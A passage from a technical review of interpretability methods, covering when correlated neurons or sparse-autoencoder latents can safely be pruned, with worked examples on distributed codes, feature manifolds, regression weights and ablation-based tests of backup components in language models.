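Other remedies constrain the dictionary. Choi and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues, who keep every direction within the range of the actual activations, and Nelson and colleagues, who shape the dictionary to make the choice of latents less ambiguous. Choi and colleagues also note that differences in size, sparsity and training make the published results hard to compare. Song and colleagues mention a method that trains several SAEs at once and pushes them to agree. Because the training produces this agreement, it is weak evidence that the latents reflect the network.

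ConSDL is also slower to train than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on relatively small models. If an SAE is already trained, finding pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and comparing where they fire takes less compute than training ConSDL.

Penalising similarity also assumes that the network doesn't use similar directions for different purposes. The earlier example of two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.98 but opposite effects shows that it could. If such latents fire together, a penalty with any margin below 0.98 would push their directions apart during training, even if the network uses those directions.

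## When correlated units form one distributed representation

A group of correlated units can be highly redundant even if no two of them are duplicates. This happens when the units represent one feature jointly, so that any few of them are enough to represent it but no single one is. Grouping units by correlation can't distinguish this case from a set of copies, and an analyst who keeps only one unit loses part of the feature.

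### Local and distributed representations

The simplest way for a network to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. It is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

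Local representations need many units when things have parts or properties that combine freely. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. With 3 sizes, 10 colours and 20 makes of car, a network would need 600 units to represent every combination separately, but only 33 if each size, colour and make had its own unit. The second scheme is distributed with respect to cars, because every car activates three units, but local with respect to colours. A representation can therefore be called distributed only relative to a particular feature.

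Neuroscientists use the related idea of a population code. A neuron's tuning curve shows its average response to each value of some variable, such as the direction in which an animal moves its arm. These curves are usually broad and overlapping, so one neuron's response is compatible with several directions, but the responses of the whole population identify the direction quite precisely.

Distribution can occur without superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a layer with seven neurons and only one feature could spread that feature over all seven. Superposition forces a network to distribute at least some features over several neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Copying also uses several units for one feature, but each copy carries the whole feature.

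### Seven units for the days of the week

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with day $k$ at the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, and has seven units that each prefer one day. On a day at angle θ, unit $i$ has the activation

$$x_i = \cos(\theta - \theta_i)$$

The Monday unit is therefore at 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 on Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 on Thursday and Friday. If all days are equally common, the correlation between two units depends only on how far apart their preferred days are:

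| Days apart | Correlation | Distance (1 − \|r\|) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.10 |

Any two of the units determine the day, although no two are copies or negatives of each other. Each activation can be written as $\cos\theta\cos\theta_i + \sin\theta\sin\theta_i$, so two units give two equations for the two unknowns, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The other five units add no further information.

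With average linkage and a cut-off of 0.7, the clustering method of Dalvi and colleagues first forms three pairs of units whose days are three apart, at a distance of 0.10. The seventh unit joins one of the pairs at 0.24, two of the three groups merge at 0.41, and the remaining two groups merge at 0.53. All seven units end up in one cluster, and the analyst keeps only one of them.

If that is the Monday unit, it takes only four distinct values over the seven days, so it can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. It provides 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day. A cut-off of 0.5 would have left two clusters, and their two representatives would together have identified every day. The whole loss comes from the last merge, at a distance of 0.53, although many other merges at that distance lose no information.

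The seven units are redundant as a set, though no single unit can replace another. Five of them can be removed, but no particular five are the redundant ones.

LASSO has a different problem with the same seven units. Suppose the label is whether the day falls on a weekend. The Saturday and Sunday units each have a covariance of 0.23 with this label, but the Wednesday unit has a covariance of −0.26, because Wednesday is opposite the midpoint of the weekend. At any penalty low enough to select something, LASSO selects the Wednesday unit alone, with a negative coefficient. This unit is a sufficient subset, since its activation is −0.90 on both weekend days and −0.22 or higher on all others. An analyst could easily conclude that the network has a unit for Wednesdays and recognises weekends by that unit's low activation. But all seven units carry information about weekends, and LASSO selects the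 Wednesday unit because its covariance with the label is largest in magnitude.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found similar representations in GPT-2, which arranges the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles.

To argue that a circle is one feature and not two, they needed a definition of a feature that can't be split. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that it falls into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

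- The parts are statistically independent. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might form a two-dimensional feature that is really two separate ones.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that don't occur together, in one of which $b$ is always zero. Dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed are an example.

A circle meets neither condition. If $\cos\theta$ is 1, then $\sin\theta$ must be 0, so the two coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them independent.

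Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to zero along some direction after a shift:

$$S(f) = \min\, I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

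They set ε to 0.1. With seven equally common dog breeds on separate axes, six of the seven points are at zero on any one axis, so the mixture index is at least 86%. With seven days on a circle, a narrow band can cover only two points, so the index is 29%. An irreducible feature has a low mixture index and, despite the name, a high separability index.

They applied this to 1,000 clusters of SAE latents from GPT-2, grouped by the cosine between decoder directions. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations using only its latents and computed both indices on several planes through the result. They then ranked the clusters by a combined score. The clusters for days, years and months, which they had already picked out by eye, came 9th, 15th and 28th. However, combining the indices slightly differently moved the months to 105th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable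 examples among the high-scoring clusters.

The circles are also slightly less clean than the seven-unit example. They appear in the second and third principal components, while the first tracks how strongly the model represents any day, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday on the circle and "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday, so the circle can also represent times between the named days.

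Finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't establish what the model uses it for. GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all represent the days of the week in a circle, but only the two larger models have been shown to use it to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B complete 31 and 29 of 49 such prompts correctly, and intervening on their circles changes their answers. GPT-2 completes only 8 correctly, close to the 7 expected from guessing among the seven days.

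### Latents that fire together

An SAE rarely preserves a distributed code. Its sparsity penalty favours a local code, in which each day of the week has its own latent, even if the network spreads the days over many neurons. The latents are easier to interpret, but their correlations barely show that they are related. If seven latents each fire on a different day, and the text consists only of equally common day names, any two have a correlation of −0.17. In ordinary text where each day accounts for one token in 10,000, the correlation is about −0.0001.

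Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B for latents that fire together more often than chance would predict. They measured the link between two latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. They then removed weak links until no cluster contained more than 200 latents, which left most latents with no links.

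One of the clusters contains eight latents that all seem to be about days of the week. Seven of them fire on one day each. The eighth fires alongside each of the others and indicates that the day's name has no space in front of it, which GPT-2 treats as a different token. Its strongest activations are mostly on "Tuesday", so an analyst who compared top examples would probably discard it as a duplicate of the Tuesday latent and lose the distinction for all seven days.

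Another cluster, in Gemma-2-2B, represents quantities. One latent fires on "some of" and another on "all of". Both fire on phrases in between, with the first weakening and the second strengthening from "many of" to "almost all of". Keeping only one of these latents would lose this graded scale and leave only a rough indication that the text mentions a quantity.

These examples come from a manual search through many clusters, so we can't use them to estimate how common such combinations are. Clarke and colleagues stress that most latents remain interpretable individually, even within clusters. They also found that clusters become smaller and rarer as SAEs get larger. A bigger SAE may have room for a separate "many of" latent. If so, the combination resulted from the SAE's small size and may reveal little about how the network represents quantities.

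Grouping units by whether they fire together also misses some that belong to the group. One cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", although a latent for "one" has the direction closest to a probe for number words. The cluster for months has no latent for May, although the SAE contains one that is not linked to anything.

### Latents that tile a curve

For a variable with many possible values, SAEs often learn latents that each cover a short range. Researchers call this tiling, and they call the underlying curve or surface a manifold. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a detailed example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

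Ten latents from an SAE variant track the number of characters in the line. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. At most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths indicate where in the overlap the count falls. Place cells work similarly, each firing when the animal is in a particular location. An analyst who kept only one of the ten latents could tell whether the line was, say, about half full, but little else.

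The ten latents trace out a single curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens with the same count, for counts from 1 to 150, and found that six principal components capture 95% of the variance in the averages. The curve twists through six dimensions even though the count is a single number. They explain this as a compromise, since a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too similar and a separate dimension for every count would require too many dimensions.

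A linear regression on the activations predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which would be a typical error of about five characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. An analyst who saw only this result could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model stores the count along one direction. This is a problem for the third premise of the pruning argument, because a single direction can be nearly sufficient for predicting a label while missing most of the structure that represents it.

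The number of latents that share a curve may depend more on the SAE than on the network. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle kept lowering their loss by dividing the circle among more latents, up to several dozen. The extra latents don't correspond to extra features, so counting latents would make the data seem far richer than a circle.

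Such curves could also use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, in which the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly with each extra latent and all the others were simply on or off. The SAE found only 3 million features, because the manifold took nearly all the latents. But when the manifold's points also varied in their distance from the centre, SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and didn't tile it. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, since their first principal component tracks strength, so the worst case may not occur in practice, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

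### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents fires for every value, and their strengths vary. The group has only as many latents as the manifold has dimensions.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions rarely fire together.
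- In dilution, many overlapping latents fire for each value, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Pruning a latent from a captured manifold distorts every value, while pruning one from a shattered manifold leaves a gap at some values and doesn't damage the rest. Of the three cases, only dilution would let an analyst remove many latents with little loss, but the analyst would have to look at the whole group to find out which ones.

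In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, allowing too few latents to fire at once led to shattering, allowing too many led to dilution, and capture was best at about four. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and checked how many latents it took to reconstruct concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Adding latents kept improving the reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions of each concept, which points to dilution. Individual latents still specialised. Among the latents for years, some fired on one decade and others on years with the same final digit.

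They then asked which measure of similarity puts latents for the same concept together. They took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures and compared them using five measures. Pearson correlation and decoder cosine did not separate the three concepts. The probability that one latent fires given that another does worked much better, as did the couplings from an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

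$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures how directly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other, given all the other latents. Captured manifolds produce positive couplings, while shattered ones produce negative couplings because latents for different regions exclude each other. An analyst should therefore group latents with strong couplings of either sign.

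This test is small, with nine latents and a visual comparison, but it is directly relevant to grouping latents by correlation. It also seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues' success with decoder cosines. The geometry of a circle suggests one explanation. One version of their method links any two latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold, then groups all latents connected by a chain of links. If seven latents represent seven days evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 joins all seven, even though latents on opposite sides have a cosine of −0.90. With only four evenly spaced latents, neighbours are perpendicular and the same threshold joins none. Decoder cosine could therefore work for densely tiled manifolds and fail for others.

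Tiling may also explain part of the instability of SAEs. Two runs can divide the same circle at different points, and both would reconstruct it well. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents reflect the same subspaces in different runs.

Bhalla and colleagues admit that grouping latents after training is a workaround, because many latents respond to several concepts at once and blur the groups. An alternative is to train latents that can describe curved shapes directly. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), each latent is a product of two weighted sums of the activations. Two such latents, $x_1 \times x_1$ and $x_2 \times x_2$, can together describe a circle of radius 1, because their sum is always 1 on the circle even though each one varies. Any weighted sum of these latents is also a quadratic function, so Dooms and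 Gauderis can work out the shape that a group describes from its weights, without a sample of text. One group they found arranges the first digits of years in a circle. They call the work an initial step.

### Sets of latents are not lists of properties

If single latents are often too small a unit of analysis, one could instead study all the latents that fire on an input. This set might list the input's properties, in which case "yellow shovel" should activate every latent that "shovel" does, plus some for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns and recording the latents that fired on the noun itself.

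Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. In artificial data made from known features, however, large enough SAEs kept nearly all the original latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates to the other SAEs. This suggests that absorption, in which a specific latent for yellow shovels would replace the general shovel latent, isn't the main cause.

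Some of the lost latents may not represent lost information. In the middle layers of one small model, about 60% of the lost latents had fired at an earlier layer. Most of these were just below the firing threshold on the noun, and few were strongly suppressed. A small change in the activations can therefore greatly change the set of latents that fire, which makes that set risky to prune. If an analyst finds that two latents always fire together on bare nouns and drops one, the other may well not fire on nouns with adjectives. Bolik and colleagues studied only adjectives before nouns, so other changes to a text could have smaller effects.

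### Four observational tests

Before deciding whether to keep only one unit from a correlated group, an analyst can run several tests on the group's activations. It helps to compare the tests' results on three groups whose structure is known: ten noisy copies of one signal with pairwise correlations of 0.8, the pair of units whose small difference encodes sarcasm, and the seven day-of-the-week units.

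| Test | Ten noisy copies | Sentiment and sarcasm pair | Seven day units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along each principal component | 82%, then nine of 2% | 99% and 1% | 50% and 50% |
| Information in the differences between units | None about the signal | Sarcasm | The day |
| Separability | One signal and noise | Two independent features | One feature that doesn't split |
| Rounds of selection that succeed | Ten, with one unit each | Two for sentiment, one for sarcasm | Three, with two units each |

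**Dimension of the group.** Principal component analysis shows how many independent directions the group's activations vary along. The seven day units clearly need two directions, so no single unit can represent them. Small components are harder to interpret. The 1% component in the sarcasm pair carries a feature, but it is smaller than each of the nine noise components among the copies. The number of components also doesn't determine the number of features, since the character count alone takes up six dimensions while two unrelated features take up two. Averaging over inputs with the same value of a variable, as in the study of character counts, removes much of the unrelated variation, but the analyst must already have that variable in mind.

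To check whether the differences within a group of correlated units carry information, one can subtract the group's mean from each unit, or the value predicted from the chosen representative, and train a probe on the remainder. If the probe can still predict a feature of interest, the discarded units were not just copies. For the seven day units, the mean is exactly zero on every day, so all the information is in the differences. A failed probe is less informative, because the remainder might encode a feature that nobody tested.

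Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. Any unexplained difference between two units therefore reflects something about the input, perhaps many small and unrelated things, rather than random noise. We can't tell from observing the activations whether later layers use that difference.

The indices from Engels and colleagues help an analyst decide whether the dimensions of a group belong together. The analyst can study independent dimensions separately, as with sentiment and sarcasm, but should keep the whole subspace if the dimensions are dependent. The answer depends on the dataset, though. Most towns in Iceland are near the coast, so in a dataset of Icelandic towns, latitude and longitude would form a rough ring and could pass for a single feature like the days of the week. The opposite error is also possible, because a group of units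 with a joint Gaussian distribution always splits into independent parts under some rotation, however the network uses them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical.

The analyst can remove the selected units and select again, as recommended in the sparse-probing work on neurons. If the second subset predicts the label as well as the first, the information was also available outside the first subset.

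### Removing voxels from brain scans

Brain-imaging researchers have also used repeated selection. A functional MRI scan measures changes in blood oxygen in many thousands of voxels, small cubes of tissue each containing a very large number of neurons. Neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated, and there are far more voxels than scans, so a sparse regression could select any of many nearly equivalent subsets.

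Rish, Cecchi and colleagues (2012), in *Sparse regression analysis of task-relevant information distribution in the brain*, used the elastic net to find voxels that predict what a person is experiencing or doing. They then removed those voxels and refitted the model to the rest. For complex tasks such as rating pain, the remaining voxels still predicted well, and useful information was much more widespread than voxel-by-voxel correlations suggested. This result is more informative because, for some simpler tasks, the same procedure found a small set of relevant voxels that stood out clearly from the rest of the brain.

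Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, used simulated networks to show that several standard methods, including regression with a LASSO penalty, each miss some kinds of distributed signal. They proposed a relative of group LASSO that favours voxels in similar locations across people without requiring an exact match. On scans of people looking at pictures, the standard methods identified face-selective areas towards the back of the brain, while the new method found voxels in all four lobes that helped distinguish faces from other images. Accuracy remained very high when they removed the areas known to specialise in faces and places. For scenes, however, the new method selected a localised set of voxels, as the other methods did.

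Both studies show that a sparse subset can predict well while leaving out most of the places that carry the information. It is less clear what the other places contribute. The face areas might send their result to the rest of the brain, which would hold something like copies. Each region might also carry a different part of the information about faces, or respond to something that accompanies faces, such as greater attention. Any of these would let a regression succeed after the face areas are removed.

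Repeated selection can fail completely to separate these cases, as in the earlier example of 1,000 neurons that each mix the same ten signals. The analyst can recover everything from ten neurons, remove them, and succeed again with another ten, for 100 rounds. The same would happen in a network with 100 exact copies of a unit for each signal, even though the first network contains no duplicates. Pairwise correlations would distinguish the two networks, since they are 1 between copies and typically about 0.3 between mixtures, but they would help much less if the copies were noisy or the mixtures resembled one another.

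## From a selected subset to a claim about mechanism

The tests in the previous section only measure activations, so they can't establish the fourth premise, that the units a regression keeps are the ones the network uses. A regression keeps units that help predict a label. Testing whether later layers use those units requires changing their activations and seeing what happens to the output.

### Predictive units that the network ignores

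A unit can predict a label for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. Suppose positive film reviews contain more exclamation marks than negative ones, and a language model has a unit that fires on exclamation marks but affects only the choice of the next punctuation mark. LASSO could select this unit because it predicts sentiment in the dataset, even though the model might not use it to compute sentiment.

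*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require, and the accuracy of a probe for a property didn't reliably track how much the model's behaviour depended on it. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the brain's visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object.

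### Large weights on units without the signal

The size of a regression weight doesn't even show whether a unit carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal of interest $s$ plus a strong distraction $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the distraction:

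$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear decoder is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two channels look equally important, even though the second contains nothing about $s$. The earlier pair of neurons has the same structure, since one responds to both sarcasm and exclamation marks and the other only to exclamation marks.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may still need age to determine whether a reading is high. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common methods for explaining more complex models have the same problem.

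The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different averages in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has 0.04. Their weighted sum reaches 0.92 because the second channel cancels some of the noise in the first.

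Haufe and colleagues also provide a correction. If $w$ holds the weights, $\hat s = w^\top x$ is the decoder's output and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels, the activation pattern is

$$p = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\text{Var}(\hat s)}$$

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the first example, if $s$ and $d$ are independent and each have variance 1, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

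They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. Weights from a logistic regression without a penalty had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A LASSO penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, while the corrected patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label, which requires no regression, did about as well as the corrected patterns.

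Haufe and colleagues stress that sparse weights don't imply a sparse signal. In the weekend example from the previous section, LASSO selected only the Wednesday unit, with a negative coefficient. The activation pattern, scaled so that the Wednesday entry is −1, has nonzero entries for all seven units. The largest positive entries are those for Saturday and Sunday, both 0.90. An analyst who computes the pattern would therefore not mistake the selected unit for the location of the weekend signal.

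The pattern is only as good as the decoder, and it can't separate features that occur together. If sarcastic reviews also tend to contain insults, units that respond to insults will appear in the pattern for sarcasm.

It also doesn't show what the network uses. Suppose a later neuron detects sarcasm by subtracting the exclamation-mark neuron from the mixed one, as the decoder does. Setting the exclamation-mark neuron to its average would then ruin the subtraction, and exclamation marks would account for half of the later neuron's variance. So the network needs the exclamation-mark neuron to detect sarcasm, even though that neuron carries no information about sarcasm. A unit can also carry a feature without the network using that unit to compute it.

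### Five interventions

An analyst with a selected subset, and a record of the groups it came from, can intervene in at least five ways:

| Intervention | What a positive result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the subset | The output depends on these units (necessity) | Other units may make up for the loss |
| Ablate everything else | The network can do the task with these units (sufficiency) | It disturbs the network a great deal |
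| Ablate a whole group | The output depends on something in the group | It doesn't show what each member does |
| Replace discarded members with values predicted from the representative | The network doesn't need what the members add (interchangeability) | It covers only the inputs tested |
| Inject a direction | The direction can change the output | The network may never use it this way |

A subset that is sufficient for a newly trained probe may not be sufficient for the network, whose later layers have fixed weights and may need other units to use the same information. Ablating all units outside the subset tests whether it is sufficient for the network. The experiment on six neurons for the word "an" came close to this by switching off nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because removing most of a layer can break the network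 for unrelated reasons.

To test whether a merge is safe, the analyst predicts each discarded unit from its representative, swaps the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones, and measures the change in the output. In the sentiment and sarcasm pair, where a = s + e and b = s − e, the best prediction of b is 0.98a. A later neuron that computes 5a − 5b would normally output 10e, the sarcasm signal. After the swap it outputs about 0.1a, which has a correlation of only 0.10 with sarcasm, so the merge loses most of the sarcasm signal even though a and b have a correlation of 0.98.

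The analyst should replace all the discarded members at once. Suppose a later neuron averages ten noisy copies of a signal and so explains 98% of the signal's variance. Replacing one copy with a prediction from another lowers this only to 97%, so each merge looks harmless when tested alone. Replacing nine copies with predictions from the tenth lowers it to 80%.

Passing this test means that the representative's activation can replace those of the other units, as long as every unit keeps its own output weights. The units may still affect the output differently, because two units with identical activations always pass, even if their output weights differ, as in the earlier example of exact copies. To justify deleting one of them, the analyst has to delete it, double the other and check the output.

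Injecting a direction into the activations shows what effect this can have, as in the experiment that used two determiner latents to push a model towards "aim". It doesn't show that the same effect normally comes from variation along that direction.

**Which value to use.** Ablation can mean setting a unit to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and these can be very different changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. They take pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false. If a unit has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ is a dose of

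$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The dose is 1 if the unit keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if it takes its partner's value. Suppose a unit is at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on the false version. Setting it to 2 is a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the two versions. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the value for the false version. An analyst who zeroed the unit to delete information about truth would instead give the network a strong signal that the statement is false.

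Any large enough disturbance damages a network, so ablations need a baseline. Hod and colleagues used random groups of the same size as the baseline in their study of neuron clusters. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control for a vision model. Its control disturbance has the same size and position as the real ablation but is unrelated to what the ablated block computed.

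### When either of two units is enough

Suppose two units, a and b, are both 1 on French text and 0 on English text, and the network's output for "this is French" is

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

On French text, units a and b are both 1, so the output min(1, a + b) is 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. An analyst who ablates units one at a time would conclude that both are useless, although the output depends entirely on the pair. LASSO would report one of the two, depending on the solver. If the analyst then ablated that unit to check whether the network uses it, the output would not change.

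The activations can't reveal this, because other rules give the same output for the same activations. Here are three, with the drop in output on French text after each ablation:

| Rule for the output | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both | Drop beyond the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

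Under the first rule, either unit can replace the other. Under the second, each contributes half of the output, and under the third, the output requires both. Ablating one unit at a time distinguishes these three rules from each other, but it doesn't distinguish the first rule from one that ignores both units, since the drop is 0 in both cases. Removing both units together does, because the output falls by 1 under the first rule and stays the same if the network ignores them. Causal similarity, which compares the effects of removing each unit, is undefined under the first rule because both effects are zero.

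With three such units and an output of min(1, a + b + c), removing any two of them still leaves the output unchanged. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of units grows, but an analyst who kept a record of which units were grouped knows which ones to remove together.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this problem. Suppose the example had a third unit, n, which is also 1 on French text but has no connection to the output. All three units would have the same activation, and removing any one of them would not change the output. Neither would a small change to any one of them, because a + b would stay above 1. No score based on these quantities can tell the backup b from the irrelevant n. After a is removed, however, removing b lowers the output by 1, while removing n still has no effect.

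They turn this into a search method. For a set of components S that the analyst has already found, each other component u gets the score

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

Here, an effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions. The method needs only two ablations per candidate, however many components S contains. In the example, b scores 1 and n scores 0.

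### Compensation in language models

Wang and colleagues (2022) found a real case of this while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output, and backup heads that take over when those heads are missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also found that when a model recalls facts, removing one attention layer can cause another to increase its effect.

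*Copy Suppression* (2023) showed that such compensation can come from more than one source. Some heads in GPT-2 Small reduce the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name-copying heads are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so the correct name loses less of its score. This mechanism differs from that of the backup heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation over a million tokens in Pythia-1B. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but removing them still caused a small, noticeable change.

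More recent follow-ups give a better idea of the effect's size. In the example with Mary and John, GPT-2 Small normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

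Given the three main heads, the search method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Starting from other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUC to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. However, only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups, and the average precision was 0.56, so a fair number of other heads also rank near the top.

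Larger disturbances also cause compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, and other components recovered 0.97 points of the lost score. Of this, 0.51 points came from backup responses and the rest from weaker suppression and the model's rescaling of its activations. When *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) removed the heads that look up information in a text, other heads compensated only partly, and accuracy kept falling sharply.

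Ahmad and colleagues dispute that other units start compensating when a signal is removed. They argue that some units always oppose the signal, and that removing the signal also removes this opposition. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the output and another responds by subtracting 0.4, for a total of 0.6. Removing the first unit also stops the subtraction, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The 0.4 difference looks like repair even though no backup unit switched on.

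They tested this on four language models judging whether statements are true. They varied the strength of the main truth signal and measured how much each of 81 later units and directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal's strength, and 52 of these opposed the signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

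A straight line is also consistent with a dormant backup. In the min(1, a + b) example with b at 1, removing b lowers the output by 1 − a, which is a straight line as a goes from 1 to 0. The two accounts differ in whether the second unit already opposes the signal in the intact network. Ahmad and colleagues find that some of their units do and others have no effect, so both accounts could be right for different components. In either case, ablating a single unit can make it look less important than it is.

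### Testing whether matched latents have an effect

Researchers often count an SAE as having recovered a feature if one of its decoder directions is close to the feature's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether the matching latents also have a causal effect. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the activations of a small artificial network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, he ablated the latent with the most similar direction on inputs containing only that feature.

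The abstract says that up to 77% of the features that passed the usual bar, a cosine of 0.90, were causally inert in the poor SAE. The paper's details don't support this. In the first run, 17 of the 22 best matches never fired for their feature, which is the source of the 77%, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the bar. A repeat with more reproducible code gives a clearer result:

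| SAE | Features that passed the bar | Matching latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

All five failures in the repeat occurred because the network stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Since latents can't be negative, each one fired for one feature of the pair and never for the other. The bar ignored the sign of the cosine, so both features counted as recovered. Counting only positive cosines would have removed all five failures. Grouping units by correlation while ignoring sign can cause the same mistake, as in the earlier example of the French and English units.

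These latents could still steer the output. Forcing one to a negative value raised the second feature of its pair 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. An analyst who tested only by injection would conclude that the latent represents this feature, but a monitor that relied on the latent firing would never detect the feature. A latent therefore has to be tested for its intended use, such as steering or detection.

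Bal also examined an SAE for GPT-2 Small using 83 concepts, such as astronomy and law. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5. One of those seven latents never fired, but seven is far too small a sample to estimate how often that happens. In the ablations, the median latent affected words for its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3.

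### What counts as causal evidence

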